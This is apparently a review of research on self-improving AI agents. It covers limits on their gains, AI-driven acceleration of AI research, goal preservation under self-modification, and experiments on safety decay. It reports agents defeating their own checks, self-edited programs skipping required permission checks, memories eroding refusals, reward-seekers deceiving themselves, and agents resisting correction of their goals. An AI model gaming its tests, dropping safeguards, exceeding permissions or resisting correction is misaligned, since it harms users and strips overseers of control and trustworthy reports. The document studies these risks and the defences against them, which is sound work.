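A coding agent can't pass more than 100% of the tests, so if its score keeps improving, the improvement must eventually slow down. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) base an argument about self-improving coding agents on this fact in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*.

Suppose an agent revises its work in rounds, and each round raises the expected quality on a scale that stops at 1. The total gain can't exceed the difference between 1 and the starting score. An agent that starts at 0.4 can gain at most 0.6, so at most six rounds can gain 0.1 or more, and the gains must shrink towards zero as the rounds continue. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also prove that if every round gains at least some fixed positive amount, the score eventually passes any limit, so the scale can't have a maximum. They checked the algebra with Lean, a program that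 verifies proofs.

The shrinking gains are less reassuring than they sound, because they may reflect the scale used to measure performance. If an agent's failure rate falls from 10% to 1% and then to 0.1%, its success rate rises by 9 percentage points and then by 0.9, even though failures fell tenfold both times. The theorem also describes gains per round, not per day. If three rounds gain 0.3, 0.15 and 0.075 but take nine days, three days and one day, the gain per day more than doubles. Improvement can therefore speed up almost until performance reaches the ceiling.

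Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues attribute the ceiling to the set of changes an agent can reach. While that set stays fixed, gains from revision level off. They hypothesize that an agent can enlarge the set by rewriting its scaffold, even if the model's weights stay the same. For example, an agent might write a script that runs its tests in isolation and keep it for later rounds. It could then make changes it previously couldn't check.

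They also assume that each set of weights has a ceiling that no scaffold built by the model can raise. An agent with fixed weights must therefore level off eventually, but its progress may surge first. Companies that schedule safety reviews mainly around new training would miss such a surge.

| Claim | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Gains on a score with a fixed ceiling shrink to zero | Proved |
| Gains that stay above a fixed amount break any ceiling | Proved |
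| A new scaffold can enlarge what a model with fixed weights can reach | Assumed |
| Fixed weights impose a ceiling that no scaffold can raise | Assumed |
| Today's agents level off because the set of changes they can reach is fixed | Untested |

The plausibility of the ceiling depends on where the system boundary is drawn. An agent with fixed weights might write a program that trains a better model, then use that model as a tool. If the new model counts as scaffold, there is no obvious reason why the old weights should limit what the whole system can do. If it counts as a change of weights, the ceiling is more plausible but no longer applies to the most worrying case.

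An agent's total improvement can grow without limit even if its gains shrink toward zero. For example, gains of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to more than any limit. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they say that an agent whose scaffold expands while its gains shrink must level off. Their proof shows that a steady gain is enough to exceed any ceiling, but not that it is necessary.

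Their experiments show agents levelling off. Agents running on two Claude models, Sonnet and the weaker Haiku, had four rounds to fix each of 55 software problems. Sonnet's average gain was 0.156 in the second round, 0.068 in the third and 0.029 in the fourth. Haiku's gains were 0.097, 0.036 and 0.033. But the averages include problems the agents had already solved, where no further gain was possible, and the problems still unsolved were the hardest. The agents also revised only their answers, while their tools and instructions stayed the same, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when a system improves its own improver.

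The other evidence comes from 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a company. In 70% of the sessions with more than one saved change, the changes got smaller as the session went on. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found the same pattern in 9,395 human programming sessions from before AI tools, so it may be typical of editing in general.

They proposed an experiment that could settle the matter but did not run it. They would give one model progressively richer scaffolds: no tools, then the ability to run tests, then code search, and finally the ability to write and keep new tools. On each scaffold, they would count the problems that the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If richer scaffolds don't raise that number, the hypothesis fails.

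The count of problems solved at least once matters because an ordinary score can't distinguish solving new problems from solving the same problems more reliably. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains on SWE-bench came with fixed models, but they may not support the hypothesis, because the new scaffold may only have made the agent reliably solve problems it could already solve occasionally.

### How much of its own research does Claude lead?

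Most of the evidence about the feedback loop that runs through whole AI companies has to come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. Anthropic's main figure since then comes from an index published on 17 September 2026. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy with no human in the loop). At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

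Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, by this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work measured was at AL5. Anthropic calculated these figures itself from internal records such as Slack messages, and says that its own models made the ratings.

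Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called these figures the clearest sign yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. They are a clear sign that Anthropic is delegating more work to Claude, but the index doesn't measure speed. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude did that share instantly while everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real speedup could be lower, because supervision takes time, or much higher, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work.

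Direct estimates of the speed-up vary widely. In a survey from Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, the company's staff estimated it at about four times, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated 1.4 to 2 times. Both estimates are based on people's impressions. A 2025 study by Joel Becker and colleagues measured experienced programmers' productivity and found that AI tools lowered it.

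### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to use such figures to test whether an acceleration is *self-sustaining*, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. In the growth equation, this means p is above 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

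Their calculation follows one trip round the loop:

1. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient, so that the same result takes a third of the compute. From past models, this adds about 7 points to the index.
2. Those 7 points make AI a better researcher, which raises the total research effort by some factor.
3. In the past, research effort and algorithmic efficiency both grew about threefold a year, so a threefold rise in one goes with a threefold rise in the other.

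The loop sustains itself if the 7 extra points at least triple research effort, because the next trip around it then starts with at least as large a gain as the first. Cunningham and colleagues put this threshold at about 15% more research effort for each point.

To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave no speed-up at the time of the first model and a fourfold speed-up by the second, which is about 9% per point, compounded. At this rate, a 7-point gain multiplies research effort by less than two, so each cycle produces a smaller gain than the one before it.

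This estimate probably overstates the feedback for two reasons. The fourfold figure is probably inflated, and it describes the tasks that people do, while research also depends on experiments that AI may not speed up as much. But the estimate could also understate the feedback, because the threefold figure for algorithms covers only pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. With the threefold and tenfold figures, their formula gives the following feedback strengths, where anything above 1 is self-sustaining.

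| Speed-up of research over 16 points | Algorithms improve threefold a year | Algorithms improve tenfold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twofold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Fourfold | 0.56 | 1.18 |

With the highest figure for both, the loop is already self-sustaining. That combination is unlikely, and the table assumes research effort grows threefold a year, which may now be too low. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than threefold, each unit of effort is achieving less, and every number in the table falls. Still, the conclusion is not firm, because it depends so much on which published estimate one picks. The two METR researchers, both among the paper's nine authors, in July described the calibration as "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and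 rapid acceleration.

The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and the recent figure may be higher. Suppose research speed doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The total increase would still be fourfold, but each of the last four points would have added about 19%, which is above the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. To find out whether it has crossed the threshold, a company could measure how much faster its research goes each time it adopts a new model, ideally by randomly assigning the old and new models to its researchers.

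## Would an agent that can rewrite its goal keep it?

Each time an AI rewrites itself, it could change its goal as well as its skill at pursuing it. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their goals from such changes.

### Omohundro's argument

The argument has three premises:

1. An agent picks the action that it expects to serve its goal best.
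2. When it considers adopting a new goal, it still has the old one, so it judges the change by the old one.
3. A successor with a different goal would do less for the old goal than a successor that shared it.

The agent therefore keeps its goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, illustrate this with an agent that makes paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. Suppose that if it keeps its goal, it has a 70% chance of getting a factory that will make 1,000 paperclips. If it switches, its successor has a 90% chance of getting the factory, but will use it to make 1,000 thumbtacks and only 20 paperclips. The expected results are

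keep the goal: 0.7 × 1,000 = 700 paperclips

switch: 0.9 × 20 = 18 paperclips.

The successor would be better at getting what it wants, but the present agent counts only paperclips, so it doesn't switch.

The third premise can fail because a rewrite may change an agent's goal and its abilities together. Suppose a rewrite doubles the expected output to 1,400 items but makes the successor want 40% of them to be thumbtacks. The agent accepts, because it can then expect 840 paperclips instead of 700. It would prefer the same rewrite without the thumbtacks, but if that isn't available, it gives up part of its goal. The argument therefore shows that an agent values its goal as a means to paperclips, which doesn't guarantee that it will keep the goal.

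### Three agents that judge the future differently

The second premise is not true of every agent that someone could build. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, describe an agent whose every action has two parts. One part affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function that the agent will have at the next step. The agent takes the action with the highest value, which is the expected size of

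u + γV,

where u is the utility of the next step, V is the value of everything after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. Everitt and colleagues compare three agents that calculate this value differently.

A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present utility function, but assumes it will keep following its present policy even if it modifies itself. A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts how its modified self would act.

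In their example, an agent plays chess by typing moves into a program. The program has a bug that lets the agent type a command to change its own utility function, so that every outcome gets the maximum score of 1. Suppose the agent has ten games to play and expects to win six if it keeps trying. After the change it would have no reason to prefer one move to another, and it would win none. Ignoring the discount γ, the agents value the two options as follows:

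| Agent | Keep the goal | Replace the goal | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0 | Keeps it |

The ignorant agent sees a tie because it expects to keep playing as before. It has no incentive to damage itself or to avoid damage, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its own computer. Everitt and colleagues say that agents are typically ignorant if their designers assume that actions can never affect the agent itself. That assumption is safe for Alexei, the video-game player in Demski and Garrabrant's comparison, because he is not part of the game.

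Everitt and colleagues prove that if the first version of the realistic agent chooses optimally, every later version will too, as judged by the first version's utility function. Suppose a candidate policy would choose a worse action than the present policy after some observation. Because the agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, the candidate has a lower expected value, and an optimal agent won't select it. The policy it selects must therefore be optimal, and the same reasoning applies to that policy's choice of successor.

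The theorem allows harmless rewrites. The agent may adopt faster code, or a utility function that halves every score, which leaves its choice of actions unchanged. It may also adopt a policy that would act badly in situations it will never reach.

The proof needs strong assumptions. The agent has to choose perfectly and know exactly how each action would rewrite it, and neither its utility nor the world's response can depend on the rewrite itself. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with its evidence. If the chess agent's goal is to receive reward, it will keep that goal, but it may reprogram the chessboard to report wins that never happened.

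Goal preservation also creates problems for designers. A realistic agent given the wrong goal will resist their attempts to correct that goal. One meant to learn its goal gradually may rewrite itself to stop learning, because a goal learned later could lead it to act against its current one.

### Agents that can deceive themselves

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, examined both kinds of tampering together. They gave an agent a *delusion box*, which lets it alter its observations before receiving them. They argued that an agent seeking reward will use the box to show itself the maximum reward at every step. An agent that expects an average reward of r without the box will use it once it believes the box exists with a probability above 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. For an average reward of 0.5 out of 1, this threshold is two-thirds.

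Ring and Orseau then put the agent's code inside the world, where the agent and its surroundings could both change it. In a simplified case, the code either stays the same or becomes that of a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and gets no reward. The original agent can collect the maximum reward from the box as long as its code is intact, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent that aims only to keep its code intact. This agent preserves its goal, as Omohundro predicted, but it no longer does anything its designers wanted. Ring and Orseau argue informally for many of their claims, and the result for the reward-seeker depends on there being only two possible programs.

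An agent that seeks knowledge would behave better. It would still have to protect its code, since it would learn nothing as a simpleton, but it would have no use for a box that fakes its observations. In a 2013 interview with Muehlhauser, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explained that an agent can't learn anything from faked observations because it already knows what it faked. He added that the 2011 version worked only in worlds without randomness. In other worlds, it might mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever.

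The simpleton first appeared in a companion paper by the same two researchers, in a bargain called the Simpleton Gambit, which offers an agent an extremely high reward if it makes itself unable to do anything afterwards except one default action. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, an agent that maximizes utility would accept. That is true if its present goal is the reward. But Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions* analyses a version in which the agent gets a new utility function that gives everything the maximum score. An agent that scores each moment by the utility function it will have at that moment accepts if the promised scores outweigh its immediate loss. A reader of Heinisch's post proposed an agent that works like the realistic agent, and that agent declines.

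Such an agent can also plan around a change of goal that it can't prevent. Suppose it chooses A or B twice, and its utility function gives 10 for AA, −1 for AB, 0 for BA and 1 for BB. After the first choice, a program will swap the scores for AA and AB. An agent that doesn't foresee this chooses A, and its altered self then chooses B, for a result worth −1 by the original scores. An agent that does foresee it chooses B. Its altered self chooses B again, and the result is worth 1. (The example comes from the comments on Heinisch's post.)

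### When giving up a goal serves it

Omohundro allowed three exceptions to his argument, which he lists in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). All three lie outside the assumptions of Everitt and colleagues.

One exception is an agent whose goal refers to its own utility function. If it wants its stored function to equal zero for as long as possible, it should set that function to zero. Omohundro doubts that anyone would want to build such an agent.

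Another exception arises when a goal takes up a lot of memory. An agent might want one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Once it has proved the conjecture, it can save memory by deleting the half of its goal that no longer applies. This changes the goal as written but not how the agent will act, unless the proof is wrong and the agent has deleted the half it needed.

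The third exception matters most, because it changes what the agent will do. Miller and colleagues describe a game in which an AI promises to reward Alice if she is nice to it. Suppose the AI gets 10 utility if Alice is nice and 2 if she is mean, and loses 3 utility by giving the reward. Once Alice has been nice, the AI gets 10 if it breaks its promise and only 7 if it keeps it. Alice foresees this and is mean, so the AI gets 2. But if the AI first changes its utility function to subtract 5 for a broken promise, it would get 5 by breaking the promise and 7 by keeping it. Alice can then trust the AI, so she is nice, and the AI ends up with 7 instead of 2 by its old utility function.

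This works only if Alice can see at least part of the change and believes the AI won't change back. Miller and colleagues point out that an agent that can rewrite its goal at will is harder to trust. If the AI expects to deal with Alice many times, it may not need the change, since a reputation for honesty could be enough.

They expect an AI that is far more powerful than everyone else to keep its goal, because it doesn't depend on how others treat it. An AI with a few powerful rivals would probably change its goal somewhat. They suggest that many equally powerful AIs competing to survive would give up nearly all of their original goals and end up with almost the same ones. This last prediction is speculative, since it assumes that AIs can inspect one another's goals and that small advantages decide which AIs survive.

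A weak agent may also change its goals, even when no promise is involved. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) mentions a very poor system that accepts payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system that gives up some of its goals to avoid destruction. Both cases fit Omohundro's argument, because each system expects its present goal to fare worse if it refuses.

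### When the goal has no separate copy

An agent can judge a rewrite by its present goal only if it can consult that goal. Flint's square-root program can't, because its code moves x towards √2 but never compares finding √2 with finding √3. If the program could edit itself and an edit changed the 2 to a 3, it would have no basis for rejecting the edit.

Designers may at first bury a system's goal in a complicated algorithm, but Omohundro expected this to be temporary. He argued that a system able to predict its own rewrites will want to state its goal clearly, so that later versions serve it. Otherwise, a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion might lead an agent that loves books to adopt the goal of burning them.

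Writing down a goal that was only implicit in a program can change it. Suppose a chess program has won most of its games and captured a lot of pieces. "Win games" and "capture pieces" may both fit its record well, but successors that pursue the second will lose games to take pawns. The program can't use its goal to choose between the two descriptions, because it doesn't yet have a statement of that goal. Writing the goal in one place also makes the program easier to retarget, so a single error there can redirect it.

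Reading an agent's goal off its behaviour doesn't avoid the problem, because Omohundro's argument needs a goal that the agent could serve better by changing its policy. Everitt and colleagues note that, for an agent that can't modify itself, any policy is optimal for some utility function, namely one that gives the maximum score for doing whatever the policy would do. If that is the agent's goal, any rewrite that changes its actions lowers its score, even one that helps it win at chess.

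*AI prediction case study 5* argues that people don't fit Omohundro's account. They don't maximize expected utility, they rarely try to become more rational, and some deliberately avoid it. This is good evidence that intelligence alone doesn't produce the behaviour he describes, but weaker evidence about machines that can edit their own code, because people can't edit their brains as directly. Like people, language models don't have a utility function written in any known place, so we need experiments to find out what survives when someone modifies them.

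### How small errors add up

Even an agent with a clear goal and every reason to keep it may make mistakes. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) show in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* that the harmlessness result of Everitt and colleagues does not hold for agents with limited rationality.

The proof for realistic agents suggests why. Each version is optimal only because an optimal version selected it. If each version instead selects a successor that achieves 1% less of the original goal than the current version would, then after 100 rewrites the agent achieves 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of what the first version could. An agent that can't rewrite itself, but falls 1% short of the best result in each of 100 separate tasks, still achieves 99% overall.

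Sudden damage adds up in the same way. If each rewrite has an independent 1% risk of ruining the goal, the goal also has a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites. If the agent checks every rewrite and catches 90% of the damage before it takes effect, the risk falls to 0.1% per rewrite, and the goal's chance of surviving 100 rewrites rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

If the agent can also rewrite the check, the goal loses some of this protection. Suppose each rewrite also has a 1% chance of permanently disabling the check. The probability that the goal is intact after 100 rewrites is then 0.68. If the check can also catch 90% of the damage to itself, that probability rises to 0.88.

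| Protection | Goal intact after 100 rewrites | After 1,000 rewrites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No check | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| Check that rewrites can disable | 0.68 | 0.0003 |
| Same, but it catches 90% of damage to itself | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| Check that no rewrite can touch | 0.90 | 0.37 |

Over 1,000 rewrites, a check that can break unnoticed gives almost no protection. Putting the check out of the agent's reach helps a lot, but any constant risk per rewrite will eventually ruin the goal. Adding a second check that also misses 10% of the damage, but independently of the first, would raise the bottom row to 0.99 after 100 rewrites. If both checks miss the same damage, the second adds nothing, just as von Neumann's voting fails when all three circuits share a design mistake.

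A goal can survive indefinitely only if the risk of losing it at each rewrite shrinks fast enough. Suppose the risk is 1% for the first rewrite, a quarter of that for the second, a ninth for the third and so on. The goal then has about a 98% chance of lasting forever. If the risk falls more slowly, to a half, a third and a quarter of 1% and so on, the agent is certain to lose its goal eventually, although the goal has an 87% chance of surviving a million rewrites. More capable versions of the agent may well be better at checking rewrites, but they may also be harder to check.

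Omohundro's argument implies that the damage is harder to undo. An agent with a damaged goal judges its next rewrite by the damaged goal, so it has the same reason to protect that goal as it had to protect the original. In Toom's grid, a wrong cell gets corrected because its neighbours still hold the right value, but an agent with only one copy of its goal has no correct copy to restore it from.

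Designers could have the agent keep several copies of its original goal and restore the goal by majority vote among the copies after every rewrite. This would protect the text of the goal, but not the agent's interpretation of it. If a rewrite changes what the agent counts as winning at chess, the agent will do something else even if every copy of "win at chess" is intact.

### Wanting to keep a goal and being able to

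An agent may also knowingly risk its goal. Suppose each rewrite increases an agent's output by 20% but has a 10% chance of destroying its goal, after which it produces nothing of value. Each rewrite multiplies expected output by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, so an agent that maximizes expected output accepts it. After ten such rewrites, its expected output has more than doubled, but the chance that its goal has survived is only 35%. With the same 20% gain, it would refuse a rewrite only if the risk were above about 17%.

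Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, expects AIs to be more reluctant. He argues that those able to improve themselves will probably fear more capable systems, for the same reasons people do, and so will try to avoid self-improvement. Whether they avoid it depends on which capabilities they acquire first. An AI that can rewrite itself before it can recognize the danger may go ahead, like the ignorant agent. One that has already learned to give a successor its own goals can improve itself safely.

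An agent that recognizes the danger may still be unable to rule it out, because the Löbian obstacle limits what it can prove about a successor and its own estimates may be wrong.

Designers can partly protect a goal, whether or not the agent wants to keep it, by storing it in memory that the agent can't overwrite. Omohundro thought that such barriers would not stop a powerful system from improving itself, because it would treat them as problems to solve. But by his own argument, the agent usually has no reason to get around a barrier that protects only its goal. That barrier would mainly have to withstand accidents, which is much easier than withstanding an intelligent agent's attempts to get past it.

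## Do safety and intended goals survive self-modification in experiments?

Researchers can't directly check whether a language model still has its intended goal after self-modification, so they measure behaviour, such as whether an agent still refuses harmful requests or acts only with permission. Worse behaviour afterwards doesn't necessarily mean that the goal changed, because an agent can behave differently with the same goal, and the base model may have had the fault from the start. How to interpret the result also depends on whether anyone measured safety when deciding which changes to keep.

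### A program that stops checking permission

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the best-controlled experiments. (Yunbei Zhang led this study, while Jenny Zhang led the Darwin Gödel Machine.) A language model repeatedly edited a small program that takes protected actions, such as opening a private record or doing something a user has agreed to. In each generation, the model wrote two new versions, usually under instructions to make the program use fewer resources while keeping every safety rule. Tests then determined which version would run next. The environment logged every action, regardless of what the program reported. The program also had to finish the work it had permission to do, so refusing everything counted as a failure.

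Only this program changed. The language model, the editing procedure and the software that ran the tests stayed fixed, so the experiment involves less self-modification than the Darwin Gödel Machine and doesn't test a system that can edit all of itself.

The edits often saved money by checking permissions less. Suppose a full check costs 12 units, reading a permission's version number costs 1, and the action itself costs 1. Ten actions, with a full check before each, cost 130 units in total. A program that makes one full check and then reads only the version number before each action does the same work for 32. This shortcut is safe as long as every change to a permission also changes its version number.

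After four generations, Zhang and colleagues changed the rules. In half the runs, for example, someone could withdraw a permission higher up the chain without changing the version number that the program read. Of 24 programs that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 were unsafe under the new rules. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to fail by leaving permitted work undone, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct.

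The unedited original program remained correct in all 72 runs. This is good evidence that the edits caused the failures, though the edits did no harm until the rules changed. The instructions to the language model never changed, and the failure was in an assumption in the program rather than in a goal.

### How a known failure keeps running

The new tests exposed these failures immediately. When the system kept editing its current program under those tests, the language model repaired every unsafe program within one generation. Problems arose when the system instead chose from an archive of old programs and relied on their old scores.

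Zhang and colleagues studied this in 48 more runs, using search code from the Darwin Gödel Machine and from OpenEvolve, a similar open-source system. In 22 runs, the system kept choosing an unsafe program through the hundredth edit, although each archive contained a correct one. In one case, the chosen program dated from the third edit and had a stored score of 0.108. It scored zero under the new rules, and the archive already held correct programs from the ninth and thirteenth edits.

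Rescoring the archives solved most of the problem. After 60 edits, all 48 runs had a program that passed the expanded tests. On separate tests that combined events in new ways, 43 of the programs were fully correct and three were unsafe, compared with six and 25 without rescoring.

Which program the system rechecks also matters. In the first 72 runs, rechecking only the program that the model would edit next left 22 unsafe programs running at the end, the same number as with no rechecking. When the system rechecked the program that would run, the expanded tests found no unsafe programs running at the end.

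A failure can persist even when the rules stay the same and the tests are up to date. Many systems keep the current program unless a better one passes the tests, so if the current program and both new versions fail, the system keeps running the current one. In 198 related runs, this accounted for all 346 generations in which an unsafe program ran after full testing had begun. Qwen3 Coder was the editor in 345 of those generations.

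Going back to the original program can make repair easier. Zhang and colleagues took 42 programs that had become unsafe and allowed six generations to repair them. When the three models that had produced the failures edited the failed versions, 14 programs were still unsafe at the end, compared with one when they edited the original programs. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had little room to improve, since together they left only one program unsafe when editing the failed versions.

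The largest experiment compared several ways of handling edits over 12 generations, while the rules stayed the same. Each method had 288 runs. Failures were most common in the 72 runs that required a user's consent.

| Method | Consent runs ending unsafe | All runs ending fully correct | Running cost saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit the current program, with partial tests at first | 48 of 72 | 193 of 288 | 60.9% |
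| Edit the original program, with partial tests at first | 7 of 72 | 269 of 288 | 47.9% |
| Block unauthorized actions as they happen | 0 of 72 | 253 of 288 | 47.9% |
| Return to a stored version that passes current checks | 0 of 72 | 288 of 288 | 43.5% |
| Apply the full tests from the start | 0 of 72 | 288 of 288 | 43.4% |

The partial tests covered half of the categories for the first three generations. By the third generation, the costs of consent programs under the first method had fallen by 70.6%, but only 15.3% of the programs were safe. Part of the biggest saving in the table therefore came from skipping checks that the rules required. The reported savings also exclude the cost of testing, which can be greater than the savings if a program does little work between edits.

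In another experiment, language models edited the workflow notes of customer-service agents and chose how much of a conversation the agents would see. The edits had no clear effect on how often the agents proposed an unauthorized change after a customer withdrew permission. The agents already did this in 63 of 672 trials before the edits, and they did it in 57 of 672 afterwards.

### Weights, memory, tools and workflow

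The tests in that study measured safety, but many self-improving systems keep changes solely because they raise task performance. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examined a range of such systems and introduced the term *misevolution* for self-improvement that goes wrong in ways nobody intended.

Changes to the weights reduced safety in every model that trained on self-generated tasks, even though the training data contained nothing openly harmful. Safety declined gradually over runs of 200 training steps. After another model learned to operate a computer by practising on its own failures, it stopped refusing harmful instructions it had refused before and no longer avoided phishing sites.

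Changes to memory made a coding agent much less likely to refuse harmful requests, without any training. The agent wrote down strategies during three rounds of ordinary programming problems. With those notes in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%.

Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with high ratings. By round 60 its safety score had collapsed. Shao and colleagues also gave leading models written records of past successes. Several of the models repeated what had worked before, at the expense of the user or the business, in more than 60% of cases. None did so without the records. Because the researchers wrote the records, the figure shows how strongly a misleading memory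 can influence a model but doesn't measure how often an agent would acquire one.

A system that arranges calls to a language model initially refused only 36.3% of harmful requests, and this fell to 5.6% after it optimized its workflow on a coding benchmark. The new workflow generated three answers and combined them into one. This looked harmless, but the combining step tended to favor more detailed answers, which do more damage when the request is harmful.

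The results on tools are harder to attribute to self-modification. After making a tool for one task, agents handled a similar but riskier task unsafely in 65.5% of trials, averaged over eight models. When agents examined outside software containing hidden malicious code, even the most cautious model rejected only 7.3% of the samples. Neither test included a version of the agent that couldn't change its tools, and such an agent might write the same insecure code or miss the same hidden code. Self-modification adds a different danger because the faulty tool stays in use.

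Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for most of these problems:

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights (one small model) | Safe responses | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Refusals of harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Refusals of harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Outside tools (Qwen3-235B) | Refusals of malicious code | No comparison | 7.3% | 69.0% |

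The remedy for the weights was extra safety training, and the other remedies were added instructions, such as telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules. In the three cases that had a starting level, no remedy restored it.

### Comparisons with agents that did not change

The memory result could be due to prompt length, since a longer prompt can change a model's behaviour whatever it contains. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that kept the same weights and gathered experience only from harmless tasks. GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful browser requests at the start, 51% when it could draw on its experience, and 38% when the researchers replaced that experience with extra instructions of the same length. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 17%, 22% and 17%.

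The content of the experience therefore caused most of the increase. It contained a lot about how to finish tasks and nothing about when to decline them, and GPT-4o became less safe as it retrieved more entries. But GPT-4o carried out more than a third of the harmful requests before it had gathered any experience, so the base model was responsible for a large share of the unsafe behavior.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared personal-assistant agents that could modify themselves with matching agents that couldn't. The self-modifying agents could change their standing instructions, memory procedures or tools. They received feedback on whether they had completed a task, but not on safety. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default.

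In the main result, the self-modifying agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the unmodified agents failed none. This greatly overstates the difference, because an automatic search had looked for tests that the unmodified agent would pass and the modified one would fail. Across all the test versions the search tried, the self-modifying agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unmodified agents failed 833 (24%).

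Even the eight-percentage-point difference may be larger than it would be in ordinary use, because the search targeted failures of the self-modifying agents. In 514 cases only the self-modifying agent failed, and in 242 only the unmodified agent did. Kimi K2.5, one of the three models that Das and colleagues tested, was also the sole judge of all the results.

Some of the larger reported declines come from experiments with no unmodified agent for comparison. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports that refusal rates in three model families fell by about 25 percentage points over 500 steps of self-improvement without a safety constraint. Such a consistent drop is unlikely to be chance, but a before-and-after measurement can't show which part of the process caused it.

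### Did the goal change, or only the behaviour?

None of these results shows that an agent acquired a new goal. An assistant that has practised finishing tasks may simply have a stronger tendency to act. Two other experiments are more informative about goals, although in both the researchers, not the agent, made the change.

In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a model spent 15 steps of a simulation under instructions to maximize profit. The researchers then changed the goal in those instructions to minimizing emissions, but left the model's earlier messages in place. In both phases, the model faced pressure to abandon its assigned goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch to the new goal in the ten steps after the change.

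Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, found something similar on a smaller scale. An agent's self-description told it to be careful and to acknowledge uncertainty. Tallam changed this to a description that favoured quick, decisive answers, and let the agent build up memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. The agent's score for decisiveness rose from 2 to 7. When Tallam restored the original description but left the memories, the score fell only to 5.4, so about two-thirds of the change remained:

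(5.4 − 2)/(7 − 2) = 0.68.

The experiment used one family of models and five tasks. It did not include an agent that kept the original description while gathering the same memories, so we can't tell whether the edited description had any lasting effect or whether the users' preferences would have had the same effect without the edit. The result still supports the earlier point that protecting the text of a goal doesn't protect the way an agent acts on it.

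These experiments show that safe behaviour can deteriorate without any decision to give it up. They don't test Omohundro's prediction that an agent would try to keep its goal, because no agent had to choose between keeping its goal and replacing it.

### When the system can reach its own test

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* paper describes a run in which the system raised its score by defeating a check instead of fixing the fault the check was meant to detect. Such gaming was more common when the agents could see the checking functions.

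The developers wanted the fault removed, but the system selected agents for their scores, so the run need not have involved any change of goal. The criterion can also stop working without being changed, if the score depends on something the agents can alter. Koch's principle requires a standard to stay stable during a comparison, but here the agents also had to be unable to alter the measurement. Hiding the check helps only until an agent discovers or guesses what the check looks for.

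The developers found no sign of harmful behaviour in the agents from their main runs. But they warn that repeated self-improvement could amplify misaligned behaviour from one generation to the next if the benchmark leaves out safety, as their coding benchmarks did.

### Which remedies work, and what must they keep fixed?

Every remedy with good results depends on something that the agent can't change.

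| Remedy | What has to stay out of the agent's reach |
| --- | --- |
| Hidden tests | The test cases and their results |
| A safety condition on keeping a change | The safety rules, the tests and the program that applies them |
| Rollback | The stored versions and the current tests |
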